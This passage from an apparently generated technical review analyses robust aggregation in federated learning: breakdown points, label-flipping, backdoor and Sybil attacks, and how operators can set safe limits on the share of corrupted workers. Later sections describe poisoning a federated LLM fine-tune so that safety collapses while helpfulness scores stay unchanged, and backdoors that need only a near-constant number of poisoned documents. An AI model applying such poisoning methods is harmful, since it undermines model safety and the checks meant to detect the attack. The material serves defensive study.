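These five rows include all three of Theil-Sen's failures and a drop to 84.3 percent for the median, whose breakdown point is one half. The median's only other result below 90 percent was 80.8 percent, in a setting where it did even worse without attackers. The pattern suggests that the server sometimes let distant values through, but it does not explain why the repeated median did not fail.

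Chance may be part of the explanation, because each figure is an average of three runs. The 75.8 percent, for example, could come from two runs that reached 94 percent and one that reached about 40. The repeated median was also more accurate with nine attackers than with none in 12 of the 16 settings, which suggests considerable random variation.

Nine attackers out of 100 workers were nevertheless a strong attack. Each worker had images of two random digits, so only about 20 had any images of a 1, and all nine attackers came from this group. For parameters that matter only for recognising a 1, the attackers therefore faced only about eleven honest workers with relevant data. That is close to the point at which no algorithm can give a guarantee, according to Allouah and colleagues' theorem on workers with different data. This limit applies to all three estimators, so it cannot explain the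 difference between them.

#### What the proof covers

The paper's theoretical analysis cannot settle the question because its proof replaces the fitted line with the median of the values. It also assumes a model with a single parameter and workers whose data come from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the corrupted workers contribute at most $c/\delta$ to the error, which is 44 times the median residual for 100 workers, $\lambda=2$ and $\delta=0.01$.

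The proof gives each value its own weight, while the real algorithm gives each worker one weight for the whole model. An attacker can therefore keep a high weight by submitting normal values for most parameters, and submit values just inside the cut-off for a few others. If nine of 100 workers do this and the weights are roughly equal, they can shift those few parameters by about four times the median residual.

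### Failures and successes that the breakdown point misses

The other experiments by Fu and colleagues fit the prediction no better. In one, ten workers trained a model for ten rounds to classify Amazon book reviews as positive or negative. Up to four workers reversed all their labels and trained for five extra passes through their data. In the table, the repeated median aggregates each parameter directly, and the last row shows the full method with weights.

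| Attackers out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.8% | 86.9% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| Median | 91.7% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Repeated median | 91.6% | 88.4% | 23.2% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
| Full method | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.4% |

Accuracy far below 50 percent on a question with two answers means that the model learned the reversed labels. The repeated median and the median should both tolerate four corrupted workers out of ten, but the repeated median failed with two, while the median held with four. The repeated median's results stay within two percentage points of those for averaging, which suggests a problem with how this version combined the values. The full method also uses the repeated median to fit its line, and it did not fail.

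On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the attackers labelled cats as dogs. With four attackers among ten workers, averaging reached 82.1 percent accuracy and the median reached 82.0 percent, even though a single worker can break the average. The full method reached 85.8 percent.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this attack because only a tenth of the pictures are of cats. With averaging, overall accuracy was 6.9 percentage points lower than in training without attackers. If the whole loss came from cat pictures, it would amount to more than two thirds of them.

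#### One backdoor attacker in ten

In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger. Fu and colleagues used a small white pattern in the corner of a picture as the trigger and "bird" as the answer. One of ten workers was an attacker. It either sent a poisoned update every round or attacked once, in round six, with an update multiplied by 100. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds.

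| Rule | Accuracy, attack every round | Backdoor success | Accuracy, one enlarged attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.4% | 99.9% | 69.7% | 38.6% |
| Median | 88.6% | 73.1% | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 88.4% | 84.6% | 87.3% | 9.9% |
| Repeated median | 88.2% | 75.3% | 87.6% | 9.8% |
| Full method | 88.9% | 9.7% | 87.4% | 9.6% |

A success rate of about 10 percent is no better than chance. The median, the trimmed mean and the repeated median all blocked the enlarged update, the kind of attack the breakdown point describes. All three failed when the same worker sent more moderate updates in every round, because the harm accumulated and these rules only slowed it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reveal the attack.

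Model size also mattered. On MNIST with a small network, the repeated attack had a success rate of about 10 percent against the median, the trimmed mean and the repeated median. All three failed again when Fu and colleagues used MNIST to train the larger network from the CIFAR-10 test, which has roughly a thousand times as many parameters. The breakdown points were the same in both tests. As with the bias of a coordinate-wise median, small errors in many parameters can add up to a large error in the model.

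Such attacks can succeed even when the workers hold similar data. *LiBRA* (2026) reports such tests on CIFAR-10, with the server taking the coordinate-wise median. One targeted attack succeeded 97 percent of the time while ordinary accuracy was 78 percent. Another succeeded only 17 percent of the time, at 75 percent accuracy.

### Why small and targeted changes escape

Breakdown is defined by the largest error an attack can cause. An attacker trying to avoid notice sends moderate values, and a robust rule can perform worse than an average against these values.

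Suppose honest values follow a Gaussian distribution and 40 percent of workers are corrupted, all sending the same value, $z$ standard deviations above the honest mean. The average then moves by $0.4z$ standard deviations. The median moves by the full $z$ for small $z$, because fewer than half of all values lie below the corrupted value and more than half lie at or below it. The median stops moving when it reaches its maximum bias of 0.97 standard deviations.

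| Value sent, $z$ | Error of the average | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.97 |

The average is more accurate than the median when a coordinated group shifts its values by up to about 2.4 standard deviations. The median resists large values because it depends on how many values lie on each side, not on how far away they are. For the same reason, a coordinated group with a small shift moves the median more than it moves the average.

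#### How errors accumulate

The breakdown point also describes a single round, while training consists of many. Suppose that the average honest gradient for a parameter $\theta$ is $\theta$ itself, so the best value is zero, and that attackers cause a constant error $b$ in every round. With a step size $\eta$,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta(\theta_t-b).$$

The parameter settles at $b$, where the honest gradient cancels the error. But if the average honest gradient is zero for every $\theta$, nothing cancels the error, and the parameter moves by $\eta b$ in every round. With $b=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, it is off by 5 after 100 rounds and by 50 after 1,000. So a bounded error in each round can add up to an unbounded error in the model.

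Backdoors exploit such directions. Honest workers have no pictures with the attacker's white pattern, so their training does little to make the model unlearn the false answer.

Targeted attacks also do harm that the distance between two vectors does not measure. A small change to the parameters can reverse the model's answer for every picture that contains a trigger while leaving nearly all other answers unchanged. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the model is for, which the definition of breakdown does not take into account.

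### Where failure comes at the predicted share

The experiment by Chen and colleagues in which four of 16 workers sent random vectors agrees most clearly with theory. The trimmed mean failed unless it dropped at least four values at each end. The same happened when the workers' data differed moderately, with accuracy of 10 percent when the server dropped two values at each end, 24 percent when it dropped three and 74 percent when it dropped four. The noise was so crude that even one random value left after trimming could do great damage.

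Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, simulated 20 institutions with artificial data resembling fraud detection data. The corrupted institutions reversed and doubled their updates. The server's trimmed mean, which dropped 30 percent of the values at each end, failed when the corrupted share approached 30 percent. Plain averaging also performed well with up to about 20 percent of institutions corrupted, but its accuracy fell to 32 percent when 35 percent were corrupted.

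The result for averaging follows from the size of the attack. If honest workers all send the update $g$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of workers send $-cg$ instead, the average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)g-\varepsilon cg=\big(1-(1+c)\varepsilon\big)g.$$

If attackers reverse their updates and multiply them by $c$, the average update points in the wrong direction once the attackers' share $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$. This limit is one half if they only reverse their updates ($c=1$), one third if they also double them ($c=2$), and 10 percent if they enlarge them ninefold ($c=9$). The one-third limit matches the collapse in Nayak's experiment. The average's breakdown point of one worker applies when $c$ has no limit.

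Nayak's trimmed mean also lost much of its usefulness before it broke down. With 25 percent of institutions corrupted, its accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for averaging without an attack. The F1 score for the rarer class, which combines the share of those cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.72 to 0.39. That is a serious failure for a system that has to detect fraud, and it happened while the share of corrupted institutions was still within the tolerated limit. The study is small and uses only artificial data, so its exact figures are weaker evidence than the arithmetic.

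A collapse near the predicted share of attackers is not always evidence for the breakdown point. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes tests with 20 to 70 percent attackers. On MNIST, the geometric median kept accuracy above 98 percent with up to 30 percent attackers. Accuracy fell to about 88 percent at 40 percent attackers and to 71 percent as the share approached one half. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, accuracy was 37 percent with half the workers corrupted.

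This seems to match the geometric median's breakdown point of one half, but a more natural explanation is that the attackers sent updates of ordinary size, which start to outweigh the honest ones at about one half under both the geometric median and plain averaging. Plain averaging, whose breakdown point is a single worker, still reached 93 percent accuracy on MNIST with 40 percent attackers and 81 percent with close to half. On Fashion-MNIST it fell to 35 percent, almost the same as the geometric median.

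### Gradual decline

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) covers a wider range of attacks. The experiments used 200 workers, 10 to 40 percent of them corrupted, and averaged the results over five runs. The next table gives accuracy on MNIST when the data differed strongly between workers. "Small shift" is an attack known as "A Little Is Enough", in which corrupted workers keep their values within the normal spread of the honest ones.

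| Attack | Rule | 20% corrupted | 30% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Average | 80.0% | 67.7% | 56.1% |
| Label flipping | Median | 86.1% | 82.7% | 72.8% |
| Reversed gradients | Average | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reversed gradients | Median | 80.7% | 68.3% | 52.1% |
| Small shift | Average | 88.5% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Small shift | Median | 86.4% | 79.1% | 56.0% |

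The median did far better than the average against reversed gradients but far worse against small shifts, as the calculation with Gaussian values would suggest. Krum, which selects a single update, did even worse against small shifts, with 12 percent accuracy when 40 percent of workers were corrupted. A server operator who does not know which attack to expect cannot use breakdown points to choose between these rules.

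In this table, the median's accuracy falls steadily as the share of attackers grows, with no sudden drop at any one share. By 40 percent, the loss is large under every attack. When the workers' data were more alike, the median still reached 90, 84 and 87 percent accuracy against the three attacks with 40 percent attackers. Its breakdown point was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data, as the theory of training on data that differ between workers predicts.

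Noise added for privacy can have a similar effect. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies systems in which each worker randomises its update before sending it. With MultiKrum, attackers had to control 20 to 25 percent of the workers to do significant harm on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a threshold well below one half. The trimmed mean also had a threshold in some tests, but accuracy in those tests was below 55 percent even without an attack.

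Other attacks do harm at much smaller shares. *XFED* (2026) describes one in which the corrupted workers do not need to coordinate. The experiment had 10,000 workers, 1 percent of whom took part in each round, and the server used SignGuard, which screens updates by the signs of their entries. The attack's measured impact was 22 with 5 percent of workers corrupted and 73 with 20 percent.

Many sweeps also make the defender's task easier by adjusting the rule to the true number of attackers. *FedLNS* (2026), on federated training of language models, sets the trimming share and MultiKrum's parameters separately for each corrupted share from 0 to 40 percent. If a rule fails in such an experiment, it cannot be because the defender underestimated the number of attackers.

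### Training and running language models

A language model can fail in more ways than a digit classifier, because it can remain helpful while becoming unsafe. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) used ten workers to fine-tune Llama3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Honest workers trained on ordinary conversations, and malicious ones trained on harmful answers. All ten sent updates only for a small set of parameters added to the model.

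The table below shows how safety and helpfulness changed with plain averaging. The first row is a safety score assigned by another language model, with higher values meaning safer answers to harmful requests. The second row is a general helpfulness score.

| Malicious workers out of 10 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 75.8 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Helpfulness | 2.72 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.28 | 3.34 |

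Two malicious workers caused most of the harm, and the third, fourth and fifth added comparatively little. The helpfulness score did not fall, so a server that monitored only that score would not detect the attack.

The robust rules barely helped when three of ten workers were malicious, although several of the rules should tolerate more. Safety was 14.8 with averaging, 20.6 with MultiKrum, 11.4 with the trimmed mean, and 12.1 with Residual, a baseline that is apparently the method of Fu and colleagues. With a different set of honest conversations, all three rules scored below averaging.

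One possible reason is that ordinary conversations contain few harmful requests. Honest workers then have little data on how to refuse them, just as honest workers in a backdoor attack lack data containing the attacker's trigger. Malicious updates could therefore change how the model responds to harmful requests, with few honest updates to counteract them.

Tao and colleagues did much better with a classifier that recognises malicious updates. The best version restored safety to 77.1 with three malicious workers. But they had trained the classifier beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, so the server had information that a median does not use. The result is little evidence of how well the classifier would work against attackers whose updates look different from those examples.

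Backdoors in language models also become more effective as the corrupted share grows. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) examines models that learn to follow instructions from many workers' data. When a tenth of each affected worker's examples were poisoned, increasing the share of affected workers from 10 to 40 percent raised the backdoor's success rate from below 1 percent to over 60 percent. Accuracy on the main task remained relatively stable.

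#### When workers hold different parts of the model

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule applies directly only when workers send comparable updates. In pipeline-parallel training, each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the workers holding the next layers. A false result can spread through the rest of the model before any server combines the workers' results.

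*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages of such a system. Each verifier compares a worker's output with a running average of earlier outputs at the same stage, and excludes workers that deviate too far or too often. The average is first built up during a period in which all workers are honest. The method assumes that fewer than half of the workers at any stage are corrupted. If 100 workers form ten stages of ten, an attacker who controls five workers in the same stage, or 5 percent of the total, violates this assumption.

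Dolatabadi and colleagues trained language models with up to four billion parameters, using up to 176 workers. They tried more than 75 versions of their attacks, and the verifiers caught the most damaging ones most reliably. Weaker attacks sometimes went undetected but raised the model's overall loss only slightly. Overall loss could still miss a backdoor that changes particular answers, and the experiments did not test for this because the attacks aimed to disrupt training.

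#### Scoring the answers of language models

Similar questions arise after training, when independent computers in a network run language models and are paid according to the quality of their answers. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with five evaluators, three of which scored each answer. The system combined the scores by their mean, median or trimmed mean. The trimmed mean dropped the highest and lowest of the three scores, so it was the same as the median.

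With 80 percent of evaluators malicious, at least two of the three scores for any answer came from attackers, so the median was past its breakdown point. When the attackers lowered every score, average payments fell by 57.2 percent with the median and 52.1 percent with the mean. Payments fell further with the median because it usually discarded any honest score, while the mean included it.

When the same evaluators added random noise instead, payments fell by only 0.5 percent with the median and 1.1 percent with the mean, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

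## What share of the inputs can an attacker actually control?

A breakdown point is a share of the inputs that the server combines in one round, but an attacker controls phones, rented machines, accounts or training data. These must first become identities on the system's list of workers, and the server then picks some of them for each round. The attacker's share can change at both steps.

### Drawing workers at random

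In federated learning, the list may contain thousands or millions of workers, of which the server draws only a few per round. Suppose that a share $p$ of a large population is corrupted and that the server draws $s$ workers at random. The number $X$ of corrupted workers in the draw then follows the binomial distribution. If the aggregation rule tolerates $m$ of them, the chance that a round exceeds its tolerance is

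$$q=P(X>m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{s}\binom{s}{j}p^j(1-p)^{s-j}.$$

If 20 percent of workers are corrupted and each round draws ten workers, the average draw contains two corrupted workers, the most that Theil-Sen tolerates. In 32.2 percent of rounds, the draw contains more than two. The median tolerates four, and only 3.3 percent of rounds exceed that.

Training takes many rounds. If $q$ is the chance that a single round exceeds the tolerance, the chance that at least one of $T$ rounds does is $1-(1-q)^T$. The table gives both probabilities for a population with 20 percent corrupted workers.

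| Workers drawn | Theil-Sen, one round | Theil-Sen, 200 rounds | Median, one round | Median, 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | almost certain | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 20% | almost certain | 0.26% | 41% |
| 50 | 6.1% | almost certain | 0.0002% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 90% | 2 in 100 billion | 4 in a billion |

When 20 percent of the population is corrupted and each round draws ten workers, about six or seven of 200 rounds should include more corrupted workers than the median tolerates, even though the population's corrupted share is only half the median's limit. Larger draws help because their corrupted share stays closer to that of the population. Even 100 workers are too few for Theil-Sen, because 20 percent is too close to its breakdown point of 29.3 percent.

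Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tested this effect with 150 workers, 30 of them corrupted. They trained a model for 500 rounds to recognise handwritten characters, using nearest neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 workers per round. By their theory, a 99 percent chance of success requires 57, about twice the threshold they observed. They also proved that beyond a certain size, larger draws reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. With 1,000 workers and 20 percent corrupted, that size is about 190 workers per round.

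The binomial formula assumes that every input counts equally, but federated averaging usually weights each update by the number of training examples used to compute it. The server may be unable to verify the number a worker reports. If nine honest workers hold 1,000 examples each and a corrupted tenth claims to hold 9,000, the corrupted worker supplies 10 percent of the inputs but has half of the weight.

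### One attacker with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party registers as many workers. Drawing workers at random does not protect against this, because the fake identities increase the corrupted share of the list the server draws from. With 1,000 honest workers, 415 fake ones are enough to exceed Theil-Sen's breakdown point of 29.3 percent. A higher breakdown point only increases the number of identities the attacker must register, which is no obstacle if registration is free and unchecked.

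Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have similar resources. If newcomers must solve a computing puzzle, a party with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. Another is that participants coordinate closely enough for the system to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can pass the tests one after another.

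In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), one malicious worker achieved its goal 35.9 percent of the time on MNIST digits, and two achieved it 96.2 percent of the time. The paper's defence reduces the influence of workers whose updates resemble each other. An attacker can respond by slightly altering each copy of an update, and *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) assumes an attacker who does so. That paper's defence is a register of authorised participants. Anyone can create any number of cryptographic keys, but the server discards updates from keys that are not in the register. This suits a group of hospitals, where somebody can check who the members are.

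Open systems try to make identities expensive instead. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) compares several ways of weighting votes on whether a model update is valid, in a network where 30 percent of the nodes are 300 fake identities:

| Weighting of votes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| By reputation from past contributions | 84.2% |
| Equal, after a computing puzzle | 62.8% |
| By a fixed initial stake | 47.6% |

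The puzzle takes five seconds of processor time, so an attacker can solve it for 300 identities in only 25 minutes on one processor. Reputation works better because new identities have little of it. But each one starts with a reputation of 0.5 rather than zero, so an attacker who registers enough of them still gains influence. Patient attackers can also behave well until their reputation has grown. A stake, money that a participant has to deposit, makes large numbers of identities expensive, but *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that its size is unrelated to the quality of the participant's model or data.

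### Estimates for large consumer services

Many experiments assume that 20 to 50 percent of workers are corrupted. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that this is unrealistic for services such as Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which had about a billion installations. An attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 percent of them. At the paper's estimate of about $25 per device, the phones would cost over $6 billion, not counting the cost of breaking into their software and avoiding detection.

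"Back to the Drawing Board" puts the realistic share at no more than 0.1 percent for an attacker who can only falsify the data on a device, and 0.01 percent for one who controls the updates it sends. For Gboard, with about a billion phones, these shares would still be a million and 100,000 phones. The figures come from surveys of federated learning and discussions with experts, since nobody had measured the share of attackers in a running service. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of such systems but also an interest in the conclusion.

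At these shares, an attacker is very unlikely to exceed a robust rule's tolerance. If 0.1 percent of workers are corrupted and each round draws ten, there is about a 1 in 40,000 chance that any of 200 rounds will include more than the two corrupted workers Theil-Sen can tolerate. In most of the experiments with robust rules, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point even with 1 percent of workers corrupted.

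Shejwalkar and colleagues also called plain averaging highly robust, but their results support this claim less well. With 0.01 percent of workers sending false updates, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 73.4 percent on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and from 85.4 to 76.4 percent on a set of shopping records. If the server draws 50 workers per round, such an attacker takes part in only about one round in 200. Because a single input can break an average, one would expect a loss of this size even from so few rounds. The study also leaves out backdoors and other targeted attacks.

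The low estimates depend on the service already blocking Sybil attacks, an assumption Shejwalkar and colleagues state openly. They argue that if an attacker could operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix that problem before using federated learning.

In a group of only ten hospitals, a single compromised hospital is already 10 percent of the workers. Contracts and professional software maintenance can make such a compromise less likely, but they do not reduce the attacker's share once it happens.

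### What fake workers cost

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, traced much of the disagreement to two kinds of attacker. Some studies assume an attacker takes over less than 1 percent of the real devices, while others assume fake workers make up more than 10 percent of the total. The first assumption suits services such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, and the second suits systems with weak checks on who joins.

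The paper estimates the cost of both kinds of attack, and of a mixture in which the attacker takes over a few real devices and uses their data to train an image generator. The generator then supplies the fake workers with realistic data, which helps them send false updates that the server's rule accepts. In its calculation, access to a hijacked device costs $1, but only one such device in a hundred runs the target application, so each real worker costs $100. The table shows attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with 1,000 original workers, where 20 percent of workers are malicious and the server takes the coordinate-wise median.

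| Attack | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake workers | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 real and 249 fake workers | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 real and 247 fake workers | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 real and 244 fake workers | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 real workers | $20,000 | 10.6% |

An attacker who spends $250 can do almost as much damage as one who spends $20,000. These prices are assumptions, but the conclusion would change only if the ratio between them were very different.

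The attacks succeeded with malicious shares well below the breakdown point, through errors that stayed bounded in each round. Unlucky draws of workers cannot explain the damage. The server drew 25 workers per round, and the median tolerates 12 malicious ones. With 20 percent malicious workers, a malicious majority should occur in fewer than one of the experiment's 2,000 rounds on average. The accuracies are also the highest each model reached at any point in training, so a single bad round could not have produced them.

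### Newer estimates

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider 1 to 10 percent malicious workers realistic. This range is far above the figures from 2021, but it too is based on an argument about the cost of taking over devices, not on a count of actual attackers. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) tested malicious shares of 0.1 and 1 percent among 5,600 workers, or about 6 and 56 workers. The results of two existing backdoor attacks differed only modestly between the two shares. A tenfold error in the estimated share may therefore matter less for such attacks than for the probability of an attacker majority.

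Chen and colleagues argue that random selection weakens attackers further. In their example, the server draws ten of 100 workers each round, and an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four into a round. But an attacker may need to succeed only occasionally, and one who controls just 20 workers gets at least four into 11 percent of rounds.

They also calculate that the chance of an attack over five consecutive rounds is only 0.001 percent when the server draws a tenth of the workers each round. That is the probability of drawing one particular worker five times in a row. If an attacker controls ten of the 100 workers, the server only has to draw at least one of them each round, and the probability of that happening five times in a row is 13 percent.

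The upper end of their range is unsafe when the server draws few workers. If ten of 100 workers are malicious and the server draws ten, attackers make up at least half of the draw in about one round in 1,500, which is enough to defeat even the median. Over 200 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is 13 percent. Many servers use no robust rule. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer rules such as Krum.

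### Open training networks

If anyone can join a network, we can't assume that only a small share of the inputs is corrupted. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on a network without control over who registered. The paper lists duplicate registration as a problem and describes two responses to it.

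One defense is to give each participant different training data. A validator, a computer that scores the submitted updates, measures how much each update improves the model on the participant's assigned data and on other data. A copied update should do no better on the copier's assigned data than on other data. A second defense is to pay each participant in proportion to the square of its score above the lowest score. One participant with ten points above the minimum earns 100 units, whereas ten participants with one point each earn ten units in total.

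These measures discourage people from seeking payment without doing the work, but they are weaker against a saboteur who does not care about payment or who has enough hardware to do the work for several identities. The paper acknowledges that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour, and that one bad update can get through before the system lowers the sender's score. The system limits the harm by scaling all updates to the same length before adding them up.

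Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same scoring method to train a 72-billion-parameter model in *Covenant-72B*. An average of 24.4 participants were active per round, and the system combined updates from at most 20 of them, 16.9 on average. The binomial formula does not apply because the validator picks the updates with the best scores. An attacker whose updates score well can take part in every round.

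The hardware requirement provides some protection, since each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips. To hold a majority in a round of 17, an attacker would need nine places, or 72 processors, which a well-funded organisation could afford. The run had at least 70 different participant IDs. The paper treats this as a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can change owners, but one owner can also hold several IDs, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent parties.

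*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an open run with 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. A central service, the Authorizer, checks each newcomer's software and issues a short-lived signed credential. The operator can exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential. These credentials keep out strangers and known attackers, but they do not prove that two machines have different owners.

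Each machine in this system holds only one part of the model, and machines with the same part average their parameters. An attacker's influence on the average therefore depends on its share of one such group. The Authorizer assigns newcomers to the parts that need them most, which makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate machines in one group. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, so an attacker's share can also rise because honest contributors leave.

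Attackers who poison training data may need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed almost constant, so their share of the largest dataset was roughly one-fortieth of their share of the smallest. Adding honest data therefore lowers the attacker's share without protecting against such attacks.

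### Setting a design limit

For a system that draws workers at random, the operator can work out the largest corrupted share of the population that it can safely allow:

1. Determine $m$, the number of corrupted inputs out of $s$ that the rule tolerates. Use a lower number if the error becomes unacceptable sooner or if honest workers hold very different data.
2. Choose the number of rounds $T$ and the accepted probability $\delta$ that any round exceeds $m$. Each round may then fail with a probability of about $\delta/T$.
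3. Find the largest $p$ for which the binomial formula gives at most this probability. This is the design limit.
4. Estimate what it would cost an attacker to exceed the limit. If the cost is too low, draw more workers, use a rule with a higher tolerance or make identities harder to obtain.

Suppose the server draws 100 workers, uses Theil-Sen and accepts a 1 percent risk of failure over 200 rounds. Then $m$ is 29, and the probability of failure in each round can be at most 0.005 percent. That probability is 0.003 percent if 14 percent of the population is corrupted and 0.011 percent if 15 percent is. The limit is 14.4 percent, about half of Theil-Sen's breakdown point.

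The next table gives the design limits for other draws, with the same risk and number of rounds.

| Workers drawn | Theil-Sen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 43.8% |

If the operator already has an estimate of $p$, the calculation can run in reverse to give the size of the draw. Allouah and colleagues offer a formula for rules that tolerate almost half of their inputs:

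$$s=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(4T/\delta)}{D(\tfrac12,p)}\right\rceil+2,\qquad D(a,p)=a\ln\frac ap+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}.$$

The quantity $D$ measures how unlikely a draw is to have a corrupted share $a$ when the population's share is $p$. For 15 corrupted workers out of 150, 500 rounds and a risk of 1 percent, the formula rounds $12.21/0.511$ up to 24 and adds 2, so the server draws 26 workers. The paper sets its rule to tolerate 11 corrupted workers among the 26.

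An exact calculation shows this is very cautious. The chance of ever drawing more than 11 attackers is about 1 in 100,000, and a tolerance of nine would keep the risk at 0.4 percent. The lower tolerance is preferable because overestimating the number of attackers makes the aggregate less accurate.

The blockchain Ethereum also randomly selects the committees that vote on its transactions. *Part 2* of an online handbook on Ethereum gives a target of at least 128 members per committee to protect against capture. If a third of all validators were corrupted, the chance that they would fill two thirds of such a committee would be less than one in ten trillion.

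The fourth step often decides whether the limit is useful. With 1,000 honest workers and a limit of 14.4 percent, an attacker must add 169 fake workers to exceed it. At Mozaffari and colleagues' prices, these would cost $169, and the puzzle from *OpenCLAW-Nexus* would add 14 minutes of computing. If the system admits only real devices that run its application, the attacker must take over 145 of the 1,000, which would cost $14,500. In a service with a billion phones, the same limit is 144 million phones.
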